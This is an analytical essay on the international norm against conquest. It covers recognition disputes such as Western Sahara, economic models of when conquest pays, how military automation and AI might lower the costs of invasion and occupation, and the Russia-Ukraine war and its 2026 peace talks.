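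Morocco's claim to Western Sahara has gained wider acceptance. In November 1975 Morocco sent about 300,000 unarmed civilians into what was then a Spanish colony, and Spain agreed to leave. Kontorovich, writing on Opinio Juris, thought this counted as force, just as a hundred unarmed men who surround somebody and demand a wallet are committing robbery. Moroccan troops also entered the territory and fought the Polisario Front, a local independence movement, until a ceasefire in 1991. The referendum that was supposed to follow never took place.

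For decades most governments recognised neither Moroccan sovereignty over Western Sahara nor the independent state that Polisario had proclaimed there. In December 2020 the United States recognised Morocco's claim, and Morocco agreed to establish relations with Israel. Israel recognised the claim in 2023 and France endorsed it in 2024. In October 2025 the Security Council adopted Resolution 2797 with 11 votes in favour. The resolution made Morocco's autonomy plan the basis for negotiations and stated that autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty could be the most feasible outcome.

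Resolution 2797 did not give Morocco title to the territory, and it still referred to self-determination for the people who live there. But the Council had moved a long way from the referendum it once promised. Russia and China abstained rather than use their vetoes. Pakistan also abstained, and Algeria, Polisario's main backer, did not take part in the vote.

### How often outsiders condemn a conquest

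In *International Responses to Territorial Conquest*, Kontorovich (2009) examined what response a conqueror should normally expect. The study covers every completed conquest since the UN Charter took effect, close to 20 in all, and classifies the international response to each as condemnation (a resolution of the Security Council or the General Assembly), acceptance or silence. Fewer than a third of the conquests were condemned, and about as many were openly accepted. If there were 20 cases, that leaves at least eight that met with silence.

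Kontorovich concluded that conquest must be rare for reasons other than non-recognition. The law professor Greg Fox had objected on Opinio Juris to an earlier version of this argument, citing Zacher's finding that wars moved borders much less often after 1945. But Zacher's finding is compatible with Kontorovich's, because conquest could have become rare due to nuclear weapons or the cost of war while other governments tolerated most of the conquests that still happened.

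The 2008 printing of Kontorovich's paper gives examples of different international responses to conquest. Security Council resolutions condemned Morocco's seizure of Western Sahara and Indonesia's seizure of East Timor, both in 1975. Almost every government treats Tibet as part of China and the former South Vietnam as part of Vietnam, and accepts India's takeover of Goa. The conquests that met with silence were mostly small, such as the islands Iran took in the Persian Gulf in 1971 and the land China took from India in 1962.

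With so few cases, the result depends heavily on how one classifies them. In the 2007 blog post, East Timor was an example of a conquest the world had accepted, but a year later it was one of the two clearest examples of condemnation. Israel's 1967 gains appeared in both columns of the earlier list. Kontorovich called the results preliminary and said that deciding what counts as a conquest was perhaps the main methodological problem.

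That problem affects the most striking examples. Few governments had ever recognised Tibet as an independent state, and many regarded North and South Vietnam as rival governments of one country. If neither counts as conquest, the record looks very different. *How to Uphold the Territorial Integrity of Ukraine* argues that since 1945 no state has turned land it took illegally into internationally valid title, apart from some colonial enclaves. An article on the University of Reading's research blog similarly finds that states have almost never conquered and annexed a large populated territory, and that when they did, other governments nearly always refused to recognise the annexation.

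The study also covers only conquests that succeeded, so it leaves out Iraq's seizure of Kuwait, which drew the strongest condemnation of all. Kontorovich acknowledged that this would bias the sample towards tolerated conquests if outside opposition can make others fail, but he doubted that opposition often does so without military intervention. A more serious problem is that the sample can't show how much the threat of non-recognition deters governments from attacking. If some governments held back because they expected condemnation, their plans never became conquests, and the remaining cases are those where the attacker expected the conquest to be tolerated.

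### Why governments withhold recognition

In *Denying the Spoils of War*, O'Mahoney (2018) argues that governments refuse to recognise conquests mainly to preserve the rule against them, which gives them a reason to refuse even if doing so rarely reverses a conquest. When a state breaks a rule and nobody punishes it, others cannot tell whether the rule still applies. After a joint public statement, each government knows that the others still accept the rule, and that they know the same about it. This makes it easier to agree on penalties next time, when each government may be willing to impose them only if the rest do.

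The best evidence comes from debates over particular cases. After Japan set up a puppet state in Manchuria, members of the League of Nations considered several reasons for withholding recognition, but by the time they adopted the policy, the only one left was the need to uphold the principle. British officials and UN delegates reasoned in much the same way about the Turkish Cypriot state that followed Turkey's 1974 invasion of Cyprus. US secretary of state Henry Kissinger cared more about good relations with Turkey, but the United States still refused recognition. Diplomats tend to cite principles whatever their reasons for acting, so their public speeches are weak evidence of their motives. Private government records are better evidence, and O'Mahoney used them for the older cases but could not for Russia's 2014 annexation of Crimea.

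O'Mahoney also surveyed 21 cases since the First World War in which recognition was in dispute. Governments collectively withheld recognition in ten cases and did not in another ten, while Kashmir was mixed. In eight of the ten cases where they did not withhold it, it was unclear whether the rule applied. Some governments saw India's seizure of Goa as the end of a colony, for example, and others were unsure whether Hyderabad, which India invaded in 1948, had ever been a separate state. The other two cases were Ethiopia, where governments gave up on the rule, and Kuwait, where they enforced it.

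States sometimes cite doubt about whether a rule applies when they have other reasons for not enforcing it. A government that does not want to confront India, for example, has good reason to call Goa's status complicated. O'Mahoney recognises that states argue strategically over what counts as aggression, but this makes the theory hard to test, since ambiguity can explain almost any failure to condemn a conquest.

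Governments withheld recognition more often in the cases on O'Mahoney's list that began after 1970, when the UN tightened the rule. They did so in three of the nine cases that began between 1945 and 1970, and in seven of the ten that began later, counting Kuwait, where the Council refused recognition before the coalition made the question irrelevant. The numbers are small, and the earlier period includes several disputes over former colonies. But the increase suggests that Kontorovich's average, which includes Tibet and Goa, understates a conqueror's risk of condemnation in recent decades.

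### What conquerors pay, and when they stop paying

Denying a conqueror legal title is the easiest penalty to impose under the norm against conquest. It requires no troops and little money, so most governments are willing to take part, and it can last for decades. Its effects are mostly indirect. In October 2024 the European Union's highest court struck down trade and fishing agreements with Morocco because they covered Western Sahara without the consent of its people. This was a real loss for Morocco, but a government that badly wants a territory can bear it. A year later the EU and Morocco agreed on new terms that again gave lower tariffs to goods from Western Sahara.

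*How to Uphold the Territorial Integrity of Ukraine* argues that limited sanctions, or even non-recognition alone, have sometimes helped reverse illegal seizures, though usually only after a long time. Indonesia gave up East Timor in 1999 after a 24-year occupation in which more than 100,000 people died. Non-recognition had kept the territory's status on the UN's agenda. But Indonesia agreed to a vote on independence only after a financial crisis brought down its dictator, Suharto, so it is hard to say how much the legal dispute contributed.

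Sanctions and war are much harder to carry out, and they depend on states with the power and the motive to act. Since 1945 that has usually meant the United States, whose leaders need some public support. In Verasight's *Americans most back using troops to defend allies under attack*, a January 2024 survey of 1,000 Americans, 59 percent approved of using US troops to defend allies, 41 percent to help the UN uphold international law and only 19 percent to secure oil supplies. Kuwait had no defence treaty with the United States, so the 41 percent is probably the best guide to a similar case today. The lower support for securing oil also shows why a president with both motives would talk mostly about the law.

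Support can look much higher when people answer after reading the case for enforcement. In Voice of the People's *International Engagement*, 80 percent of Americans, including large majorities of both parties, wanted their country to uphold the principle of collective security. Respondents had first read that German and Japanese invasions led to the Second World War and that the UN Charter prohibits aggression. They were also asked about a principle, which is easier to support than a particular war.

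Opposition can come from the conqueror's own citizens too. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Prioritize Using US Troops Defensively* found that 21 percent of Americans favoured using troops to expand US territory, while 81 percent favoured using them to defend allies. *Contemplating Conquest*, by Cavari, Efrat and Yair, found that Israelis were more willing to support military control of the Syrian land Israel seized after Assad's fall than civilian settlement or annexation, and interprets this as a sign that the norm restrains public opinion. The norm may not restrain policy much, since the Golan was also under military control for 14 years before Israel extended its law there. Many Jewish Israelis do not accept the norm at all, according to survey findings published in The Jerusalem Post.

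States often drop these penalties when they want something from the conqueror. The League of Nations put economic sanctions on Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935. By the end of 1938 most governments had recognised the conquest, as O'Mahoney recounts, partly because they wanted Italy's help against Germany. In 2020 the United States recognised Morocco's claim to Western Sahara because it wanted Morocco to establish relations with Israel. In both cases the victim had little to offer.

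Claims against a conquest can lapse because nobody is left to press them. South Vietnam's government disappeared in 1975, and the unified country joined the UN in 1977. Kuwait's rulers, by contrast, escaped to Saudi Arabia with access to large foreign investments, and other governments continued to treat them as Kuwait's lawful representatives. Taking a whole country may provoke the strongest response, but it can also remove the government that would have demanded that response.

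## The Persian Gulf's oil: when conquest pays and what automation changes

Iraq lost Kuwait because other states sent an army to take it back. If they had stayed out, Iraq might have profited from the conquest. Oil suits a conqueror unusually well because its owner cannot move it before the invader arrives and a small workforce can extract it. So if conquest doesn't pay in the Persian Gulf, it probably pays in few other places.

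### How productivity changes the cost of conquest

The usual economic explanation for the decline of conquest is that rich countries have better uses for their people and machines. Andrew Coe and Jonathan Markowitz (2021), in *Crude Calculations*, accept that effect but add a second one that works against it. Their argument rests on a short formula:

profit = benefits − (opportunity cost per asset × assets used)

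An asset here is a worker or machine that a state sends to seize and hold territory. Its opportunity cost is what it would have produced in the civilian economy. Higher productivity raises the opportunity cost of each asset, but it can also reduce the number of assets the conqueror needs.

Suppose taking a province requires 100,000 people for a year, each of whom would otherwise have produced goods worth $50,000. The conquest then costs $5 billion in lost output. If better factories double what each person produces at home, the cost rises to $10 billion. If better weapons then halve the number of people the army needs, the cost falls back to $5 billion. The effect of innovation on the cost of conquest therefore depends on whether it is mainly civilian or mainly military.

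In the late 19th century, new military technology gave invading armies the advantage in Africa. At Omdurman in Sudan in September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns and artillery killed at least 10,000 people and lost about 50. Part of the same army met the French at Fashoda a few weeks later. Britain was one of the richest countries in the world and its labour was expensive, but the campaign needed little British labour. Most of the soldiers were Egyptian or Sudanese, and they cost Britain less than British soldiers did.

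### What the United States and Iraq stood to gain

Coe and Markowitz apply the formula to two countries with very different productivity. In 2007 dollars, the United States in 2003 would have gained $82 billion a year and paid $198 billion, a loss of $116 billion. Iraq in 1990 would have gained $159 billion and paid $123 billion, a profit of $36 billion. Iraq's estimated gain is for a much larger prize than a year of Kuwait's oil exports, which were worth less than $20 billion in the same dollars.

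Because the figures are bounds, a finding that conquest would lose money is most convincing if the estimate of benefits is generous and the estimate of costs is low, and a finding that it would make money is most convincing if the reverse is true. The American result also has much more room for error than Iraq's. Benefits would have to be 2.4 times as large, or costs 59 percent lower, for the United States to break even, while Iraq's profit would disappear if costs were 29 percent higher or benefits 23 percent lower.

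The American figure helps explain why the United States did not annex Iraq after invading it in 2003. On these numbers, the expense was reason enough even without the norm, since a completely selfish American government would still have done better to buy the oil.

The Iraqi figure suggests the opposite. Iraqi workers produced much less than American ones, so Iraq lost less output by making them soldiers. It also had a huge army left over from the war with Iran, and debts of tens of billions of dollars. Coe and Markowitz infer that low profits can explain why the most productive states gave up conquest, but that less productive states need some other restraint, which the norm provides.

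The formula leaves out norm-driven costs, so it can show what a conqueror would do without them. The 1990 embargo stopped all but 3 percent of Iraq's exports, and losing less than a quarter of the benefits of conquest would have been enough to eliminate the profit. If Iraq had kept only 3 percent of those benefits, a profit of $36 billion would have become a loss of about $118 billion.

Iraq stayed in Kuwait anyway. Saddam Hussein may have expected the embargo to collapse, or may have cared about things the formula leaves out, such as prestige and survival in office. The formula also omits the value that families and voters place on a soldier's life beyond what the soldier would have produced, so it understates the losses from conquest, particularly for a democracy.

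The estimates imply that something had to restrain Iraq, but it could have been American power rather than the norm, since Washington had its own reasons to protect Gulf oil. We can't tell from an estimate of Iraq's profits how much of the penalty would have remained without the norm.

### How far costs would have to fall

The American calculation can roughly illustrate what automation would have to achieve, although Coe and Markowitz did not design it for that purpose. American costs were 2.4 times the benefits. If the benefits and the opportunity cost of each asset stay the same, conquest starts to pay when the number of assets needed has fallen by a factor of 2.4. If the opportunity cost of each asset rises, the required factor rises in proportion.

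The table gives the largest share of the original force that the United States could use and still break even. If AI doubled what a worker or machine could earn at home, for example, the invasion and occupation could use only about a fifth as many workers and machines.

| Opportunity cost per asset | Share of original assets, same benefits | Share of original assets, doubled benefits |
|---|---|---|
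| Unchanged | 41% | 83% |
| Doubled | 21% | 41% |
| Five times higher | 8% | 17% |
| Ten times higher | 4% | 8% |

These thresholds are hard to meet for a country in an economic boom. A tenfold rise in civilian productivity would require an army to do the same job with one twenty-fifth of the people and machines. A state like Iraq in 1990 needs no such improvement. If it had bought weapons that halved the force it needed while its civilian economy stayed the same, its profit would have risen from $36 billion to about $98 billion.

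If military AI spreads faster than civilian economic growth, it is therefore most dangerous in the hands of poorer states, for which conquest may already be profitable. The country that leads in AI, the focus of much of the worry about conquest, may be able to win almost any war, but it would also give up the most by fighting one.

The number of assets an attacker needs also depends on the defender. If Kuwait and Saudi Arabia had automated their defences at the same rate as Iraq automated its army, Iraq might have needed as large a force as before. The Battle of Omdurman was so one-sided because only one army had more than a few machine guns.

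### Which way AI pushes each term

Faster civilian growth raises the opportunity cost of each asset as long as workers and machines are scarce. This could reverse once machines become abundant. A machine's opportunity cost is what it could earn in its next best use, which in a competitive market is roughly the cost of owning it.

Suppose a robot costs $50,000 to build and lasts five years. If investments return 10 percent a year, it has to earn about $15,000 a year, $10,000 to cover wear and $5,000 to match that return. During an AI boom, investments might return 50 percent, because every robot can help to build more robots. The robot would then have to earn $35,000 a year, so the opportunity cost of sending it to war would more than double. Suppose the boom later ends, returns fall back to 10 percent and a robot costs only $10,000 to build. The opportunity cost would then be $3,000 a year.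 If every asset in the American sum fell in cost by the same proportion, conquest would pay even if it took twice as many of them.

These numbers are invented, but the order of events is plausible. Conquest might look like a waste of scarce machines during the boom. Afterwards, a country might have machines to spare for it. So a country could be more peaceful in the early years of transformative AI than in the later ones, even if its intentions stayed the same.

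Replacing soldiers with robots affects both terms. A robot could also be earning money at home, so sending one instead of a soldier saves money only if it does more of the job or would have earned less at home. Soldiers are also getting scarce, which gives governments a reason to use robots that is unrelated to conquest. A guest contributor to the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that ageing countries will need machines to fight for them, according to Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics & Peace. China's workforce is projected to shrink by at least a quarter by 2050, and Germany has trouble finding enough volunteers for its army. As a workforce shrinks, the civilian economy loses more output for each person who becomes a soldier, and robots would remove that restraint on war.

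According to RAND's *Russia's Asymmetric Response to 21st Century Strategic Competition*, the Russian military wants unmanned systems to replace soldiers rather than support them. Its leaders might also accept fully autonomous weapons if these become technically feasible.

Coe and Markowitz's distinction is harder to apply to dual-use research, which serves both civilian and military purposes. Software that lets a machine walk through a warehouse may also let it walk through a building under fire, so one innovation can both raise the opportunity cost of sending a machine to war and reduce the number of machines an army needs. RethinkX argues in *Why does a large robotic workforce automatically mean a large robotic army* that a country could convert its civilian robots into a fighting force quickly and cheaply. If so, the robots would do civilian work until the invasion, and the country would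 lose only their output for the weeks they were away.

That prospect is easy to exaggerate. Vision of Humanity reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024. This is evidence that China can manufacture machines in quantity, but most industrial robots are arms fixed to a factory floor and could not patrol a street. Mobile robots built for civilian work would also need protection from jamming and hacking. An occupation lasts for years, and the machines policing it could not return to civilian work during that time.

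AI raises demand for energy and minerals, which makes territory that has them more valuable to a conqueror. Gulf oil may gain less value than gas fields and copper mines, because data centres run on electricity and little of the world's electricity comes from oil. A rich country can also buy the oil it needs, so owning the wells adds only the difference between the market price and the cost of production, unless the country expects somebody else to cut off its supply. Fear of being cut off is therefore a stronger economic motive for conquest than demand alone, and an AI race could increase that fear among governments.

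### Why cheaper fighting could revive territorial war

*Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019) starts from the same economics. With modern weapons, ancient Rome might have conquered all of Eurasia, but it would have needed a modern industrial economy to make them, and such an economy gains more from commerce than from conquest. Gartzke argues that automation matters because it changes the cost of fighting and of holding land afterwards.

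Tanks and aircraft took over much of soldiers' physical work and reduced the number of people in combat, but somebody still had to be close enough to make decisions. Remote control and automation remove that need. A government that expects few casualties can use force without first persuading the public that the cause is worth dying for, so Gartzke expects it to use force more often.

Those conflicts would also resolve fewer disputes. War can end a dispute because each side learns how strong the other is and how much it is willing to suffer. A country can demonstrate strength with a robot army, but losing robots reveals little about what it would sacrifice. The loser can refuse to give in and build more robots. Gartzke therefore expects frequent, inconclusive fighting, much of it below the level of open war, and a search for targets whose loss hurts more than the loss of machines, most obviously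 civilians. In the Second World War, Britain and the United States invested in bombers partly to avoid another slaughter in the trenches. Because bombing equipment from a distance did not make their enemies surrender, they ended up killing enormous numbers of civilians.

This problem affects coercion much more than conquest. Coercion works only if the victim decides to comply, whereas a conqueror can take what it wants without consent. Gartzke points to Iraq in 1991, when Saddam Hussein could still refuse to leave Kuwait after weeks of bombing, and it took a ground attack to remove his army. If automation makes threats less convincing and ground easier to take, governments have a reason to seize land instead of bargaining over it.

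Automation would help ground forces most. Air forces and navies have relied on expensive machines for a century, while armies still need large numbers of people, especially after the fighting ends. As Gartzke puts it, "Heavy bombers and submarines are pretty poor at crowd control." Gartzke thinks the high labour cost of suppressing foreign populations helped end European colonialism, and that powerful countries turned to local dictators to do the job instead. Cheap ground robots that could patrol, guard and search would make direct rule affordable again.

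In *Democracy and Robots*, a 2018 slide deck, Gartzke describes a possible "second colonial era". A state can make what it wants, buy it or take it, and it will take more when taking becomes cheaper. He suggests that a technological power could occupy Iraq with more patience than before, because staying would cost little, and he lists Saudi Arabia as another possible target. The motive would be less to obtain goods than to gain a strategic advantage, for example by replacing a government that refused to cooperate.

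Two of Gartzke's own points limit this prediction. First, when machines build the machines that fight, military power comes from factories, and farmland and young men add little to it, so a victor might prefer to destroy an enemy's factories rather than take its land. Second, economies that depend on knowledge are hard to exploit by force, because a conqueror can't easily compel people to have good ideas. The first point makes most territory less attractive and the second protects the richest countries, but neither does much to protect a country whose wealth comes from oil or minerals.

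Gartzke's prediction that fighting will be frequent but inconclusive also fits badly with large conquests. A conqueror that wants to keep Saudi Arabia needs the war to end, or at least to become minor enough to ignore. The theory fits small seizures better, because both sides can tolerate an unsettled dispute for decades.

### Whether robots make leaders readier to use force

RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) uses game theory to examine part of this argument. It models a confrontation between major powers over a third country, and how autonomous weapons would change each side's choices. It is a doctoral dissertation, which its author submitted in August 2023 and RAND published in July 2026.

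In the model, such weapons could make war more likely by improving the attacker's chance of success, reducing the economic cost of the war or increasing the political benefits of fighting. The first two effects fit Coe and Markowitz's formula, since a better chance of success raises the expected benefits, but the third is not part of it. None of the effects is certain, but each would give America's competitors slightly more reason to use force against a third country.

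The author advises the United States that technology that improves its chance of winning or makes mobilisation cheaper would help deter attacks, because it makes a promise to defend another country more believable. The author does not recommend concentrating on making the fighting itself economically cheaper. This matters for the norm because victims of conquest often depend on a distant power to defend them. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the coalition took more than five months to assemble its forces and start the war. A defender that could send machines within days might have stopped Iraq at the border or persuaded it not to invade.

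If people oppose wars mainly because soldiers die, sending robots should make them more supportive. The dissertation also tested this idea on Russians and found that using robots had no significant effect on their support for a hypothetical military intervention. Moral arguments had the most influence.

This null result counts against the idea that using robots will automatically make the public approve of conquest. It doesn't refute Gartzke's argument, because it comes from one scenario and the argument is mostly about leaders and about countries that are sensitive to casualties. Russia's government had already shown that it could fight a war with heavy losses without much public consent. The norm could also still influence public opinion, because people who respond to moral arguments may respond to the argument that taking another country's land is wrong. But they may equally respond to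 the claim that their government is rescuing compatriots across the border, which is how conquerors usually present their wars.

Automation could lead to conquest without war. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, points out that a state facing a much stronger enemy should be more willing to make concessions. If AI gives one country a clear military lead, war may become less likely and other states more likely to give up territory under threat. The UN Charter forbids such threats, but other governments find it harder to organise a response when there has been no invasion and the victim has signed a treaty.

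The concession depends on the weaker state knowing how weak it is. Many military uses of AI rely on secrecy and surprise, so the stronger state may not want to reveal what its systems can do. The weaker state might then refuse a demand it would have accepted with better information, leading to a war that both governments would have preferred to avoid.

### Why war is a difficult place to automate

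Arguments that automation will make conquest cheap assume that the machines will work, but Lindsay (2023) gives reasons to doubt this in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. AI makes predictions, in the broad sense of filling in missing information, and people have to supply good data and decide what to do with the results. Companies can do both because contracts, technical standards and courts give them stable conditions, in which they can collect large amounts of consistent data and agree on what they want.

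War disrupts all of this. Armies fight rarely, each war differs from the last, and the enemy deliberately changes its behaviour to make past data useless. Governments, generals and allies also disagree about aims. Lindsay checks war against eight conditions under which machine learning works well, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, and finds that it fails nearly all of them. The conditions include clear goals, large data sets and a task that changes slowly. The main exception is tolerance for error, since armies are used to making mistakes, but even that does not extend to nuclear operations or hostage rescues.

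Lindsay compares today's hopes with those for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned from one of its advisory panels in 1985, argued that nobody could write reliable software for a battle whose conditions the enemy would choose, or test it before the one time it had to work.

Lindsay expects AI to do best in military work that most resembles civilian work, such as logistics, personnel, medicine and intelligence analysis. Even there, armies will need more people to maintain the systems and correct them when circumstances change. Armies of fully autonomous robots may be impossible.

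Since Lindsay made this argument in 2023, AI models have become able to plan and carry out long tasks, and they now write much of the software that human programmers would once have had to repair in the field. This weakens the claim that judgement must stay with people. The difficulty of learning from rare events against an enemy who adapts is more durable, because it comes from war itself and would limit even a very capable machine.

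The objection also leaves more room for cheap conquest than it might seem to. Logistics and administration employ a large share of any modern army, so if AI automated only those jobs, it could greatly reduce the number of people needed, even if no robots fought. It would be hard to reach the one-fifth in the table this way alone, but a poorer state with a smaller gap to close would not need so large a reduction.

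Lindsay adds in 2024 that automated war has not been cheap in practice. Both sides in Ukraine have used huge numbers of drones, and the result has been a war of attrition. One would expect this when the defender automates too, because each machine costs less but each side needs more of them.

### Policing an occupied population with machines

Holding a country usually takes longer than invading it and can take more people. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual gave a usual minimum of 20 soldiers and police for every 1,000 residents. Iraq had about 25 million people in 2003, which implies a force of about 500,000. The manual counts local police toward this total, but the occupiers had disbanded the Iraqi army and had fewer than 200,000 foreign troops in the country throughout the occupation.

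Machines could do some of this work, since they can watch roads, check identities at a gate and search intercepted messages for names. Gartzke notes that Israel already uses remotely controlled combat systems to patrol its borders, and suggests that other states may be able to "dial in" an occupation from afar. An operator at home could then oversee a dozen patrols, with no risk of being killed.

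Oil is well suited to this kind of policing because fields, pipelines and export terminals are in fixed places, often with few people nearby. After 2003, insurgents attacked Iraq's pipelines hundreds of times, and oil production took years to recover. Drones and sensors that spotted saboteurs in open desert might have prevented many of the attacks. A conqueror that wanted only the oil could guard the wells and leave the cities alone, as long as the people in the cities did not organise an army.

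Governing the cities is harder. Lindsay thinks surveillance and repression are among the most promising political uses of AI because they take place inside a society whose institutions produce the necessary data. A government has records of its citizens' addresses, relatives, phones and bank accounts, and officials who know how to use them. A foreign army that has just fought its way into a capital may have neither, because fighting can destroy registries, drive out officials and displace millions of people. Automated policing should therefore work best in places that the occupier has held for years or captured with the state intact. It may help a conqueror keep territory more than it helps at the start of an occupation, when insurgencies often take hold.

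Even good surveillance only shows an occupier what people are doing. Somebody still has to settle disputes, restore the water supply and persuade local people to cooperate. If an occupier needs local doctors and engineers, it has to offer them something. More capable AI could take over some of their work, and the occupier would then lose a practical reason to treat them well. Conquerors have sometimes driven out populations that wouldn't cooperate. Gartzke thinks automation removes one motive for this, because civilians matter less as future soldiers. But automation also makes them less useful as workers, which weakens a reason to let them stay, so expulsion could become either more or less likely.

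Resistance would probably move to places without machines. Lindsay cites evidence that militants attacked by drones carry out more terrorist attacks on civilians. Insurgents who can't find enemy soldiers to shoot may attack the occupier's cities or allies. President Clinton withdrew American forces from Somalia after 18 soldiers died in Mogadishu in 1993, and insurgents have good reason to think that casualties still influence democracies. An automated occupier could therefore also have to guard its own population, which estimates of the troops needed abroad don't include.

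The same machines can control that population. Gartzke warns that tools for suppressing foreigners also make repression cheaper at home, and that a government which no longer needs its people as soldiers or workers has less reason to listen to them. Opposition from a conqueror's own citizens is one of the penalties that support the norm, and a government with robot police could ignore more of it.

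## Russia's war against Ukraine

Most claims about automated conquest are predictions, but this war provides some evidence because Russia and Ukraine have been fighting with drones for almost five years. The war also tests the norm's older supports. Russia is a nuclear power, traded heavily with the countries that later punished it, and had promised in writing to respect Ukraine's borders.

### From Crimea to the Abu Dhabi talks

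In late February 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea's parliament and surrounded the Ukrainian garrisons on the peninsula. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March after a hurried referendum, with very few deaths. It then armed separatists in eastern Ukraine and sent troops to help them, in a war that killed about 14,000 people over the next eight years.

The full-scale invasion began on 24 February 2022. The attack on Kyiv failed within weeks, but Russia took large areas of the south and east. In September it claimed to annex four more regions (Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson), although it did not fully control any of them. Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson six weeks later.

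Russia occupies about a fifth of Ukraine, and that share is growing very slowly. Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, puts Russian gains in 2026 at about 1,700 square kilometres (Vivdych 2026, *Russia took about 1,700 km² of Ukraine in 2026*). Russia claims 6,500, but even that would be about 1 percent of the country.

Talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November ended without a breakthrough. By 4 December nobody had set a date for another round, and Britain and France had accused Russia of "blatant stalling tactics" (Fenbert, 2026, *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions*). The main obstacle is land. Russia still demands the part of Donetsk that Ukraine holds (Zoria, 2026, *Day one in Abu Dhabi*).

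The American plan would turn Donbas (Donetsk and Luhansk) into a demilitarised zone. Ukraine would give up joining NATO in return for investment and EU membership, and Russia would get sanctions relief. Meduza's *The U.S. proposes a demilitarized zone in Donbas* (2026) quotes a source close to the Ukrainian president's office who said Kyiv would accept an immediate ceasefire along the front line but would not give up territory. Vladimir Putin replied that Ukraine had no territory there to lose, because the land belonged to "historical Russia". Meduza's *US proposed Ukraine redraw Donetsk and Luhansk borders* (2026) reports that American negotiators have also suggested redrawing the boundaries of the two regions, which would let Russia claim to control all of Donetsk and Luhansk without capturing every town now in them.

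Russia also wants other governments to recognise its annexations, including those of places its army has never reached. Only a few, such as North Korea, have recognised any of them. The United States has come closer to doing so than its allies. In April 2025 its envoys circulated terms that offered legal recognition of Russian rule in Crimea. A draft plan that November offered de facto recognition of Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk, which would acknowledge Russian control without accepting Russian sovereignty. Neither proposal became an agreement.

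### How a nuclear arsenal protected the conqueror

A coalition army freed Kuwait, but no government has sent troops to fight for Ukraine, mainly because Russia has nuclear weapons. President Biden ruled out sending American troops and refused to enforce a no-fly zone because shooting down Russian aircraft could have started a war between nuclear powers. The United States also supplied heavier weapons in stages, watching how Russia reacted to each. It sent long-range rocket launchers in June 2022 and promised tanks in January 2023, but did not let Ukraine fire American long-range missiles into Russia until November 2024.

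In Ukraine, nuclear weapons made attempting conquest safer for Russia by keeping the states most able to enforce the norm out of the fighting, even though such weapons are supposed to deter conquest.

Russia's nuclear threats did not force other countries to accept its annexations. When Putin announced them in September 2022, he promised to defend the new regions by every means available. Ukraine still retook the city of Kherson, and in August 2024 it invaded Russia's own Kursk region. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in either case, although CIA director William Burns later said there had been a genuine risk that it would in the autumn of 2022. Its threats seem to have been credible as a response to direct NATO intervention, but much less credible as a way to keep newly seized land.

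NATO's nuclear protection worked better for its members. Western weapons reached Ukraine through Poland and Romania for years, and Russia did not bomb the depots there. Russia wants to weaken that protection. *Peace Talks or a New Map of Europe?* (Lippold, 2026) describes a paper that the Russian delegation presented at Abu Dhabi, which demanded that NATO pull back to its 1997 positions and that Britain and France stop covering other Europeans with their nuclear deterrents. If these demands were met, Poland and the Baltic states, which joined NATO after 1997, would be in a position more like Ukraine's.

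Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads from the Soviet Union and agreed to give them up. In return, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994 to respect Ukraine's existing borders and not to use force against it. The memorandum did not oblige anyone to defend Ukraine. If Ukraine was attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons, the signatories would ask the UN Security Council to help, but Russia has a veto there.

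Keeping nuclear weapons would have been difficult for Ukraine. Moscow controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to build an arsenal it could use, while losing Western aid it badly needed. Still, other governments may give more weight to the fact that Russia later invaded, and conclude that a country should never give up nuclear weapons in exchange for a promise.

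The evidence that they have drawn this lesson is mixed so far. A Chicago Council on Global Affairs survey found that 71 percent of South Koreans wanted their country to have nuclear weapons, but it was conducted in December 2021, before the invasion. Finland and Sweden responded to the war by joining NATO, which gave them nuclear protection without building their own weapons. That protection depends on the American promise to defend them. In March 2025, as doubts about that promise grew, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk told parliament that Poland should look at options involving nuclear weapons.

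### Why trade did not prevent the invasion

In 2021 the European Union got about 45 percent of its imported gas from Russia. Many German politicians had argued that such trade would make war too expensive for both sides. The war did become expensive, but Putin had good reasons to expect otherwise. Sanctions after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 were fairly mild, and a year later European companies agreed to help build Nord Stream 2, a second pipeline from Russia to Germany. Putin also seems to have expected a quick victory, which would have left Europe little time to respond. Mutual dependence can also deter either side, and the one afraid to act may be the customer if it cannot easily replace its supplier.

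Trade can deter an attack only if the attacker expects to lose that trade. Russia lost far more after its 2022 invasion than it had in 2014. Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, roughly half the total. Its pipeline gas exports to Europe fell from about 150 billion cubic metres in 2021 to about 30 billion in 2023, and the main pipeline to China can carry only about a quarter of the 2021 volume. Gazprom, the state gas company, lost about $7 billion in 2023, its first annual loss in more than 20 years.

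Russia's economy as a whole suffered less than these figures suggest. At the end of 2023, the US Treasury estimated that it was more than 5 percent smaller than forecasters had expected before the war. For an economy of about $2 trillion, that is roughly $100 billion a year. The US government had imposed sanctions and wanted them to look effective, and the estimate cannot separate their effects from those of the war itself. The economy grew by about 4 percent in both 2023 and 2024 as military spending rose, then slowed to about 1 percent in 2025.

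Sanctions were also slow to take effect. Energy prices jumped in 2022, so Russia earned more from exports that year even as it sold less gas. When Europe stopped buying most Russian oil, India and China bought it at a discount. Fewer than 50 countries imposed sanctions, about a third of the number that condemned the invasion at the United Nations.

A penalty of this size can make conquest unprofitable without stopping it, as the embargo on Iraq had already shown. Putin's stated reasons for the war had little to do with profit. *The Return of Conquest?* notes that as early as 2008 Putin said Ukraine was "not even a state". Sanctions work better against a government that weighs territorial gains against financial losses. They may still discourage other governments, which can now see that Western countries will freeze a central bank's reserves. But China can also prepare for such a freeze, for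 example by holding fewer dollars.

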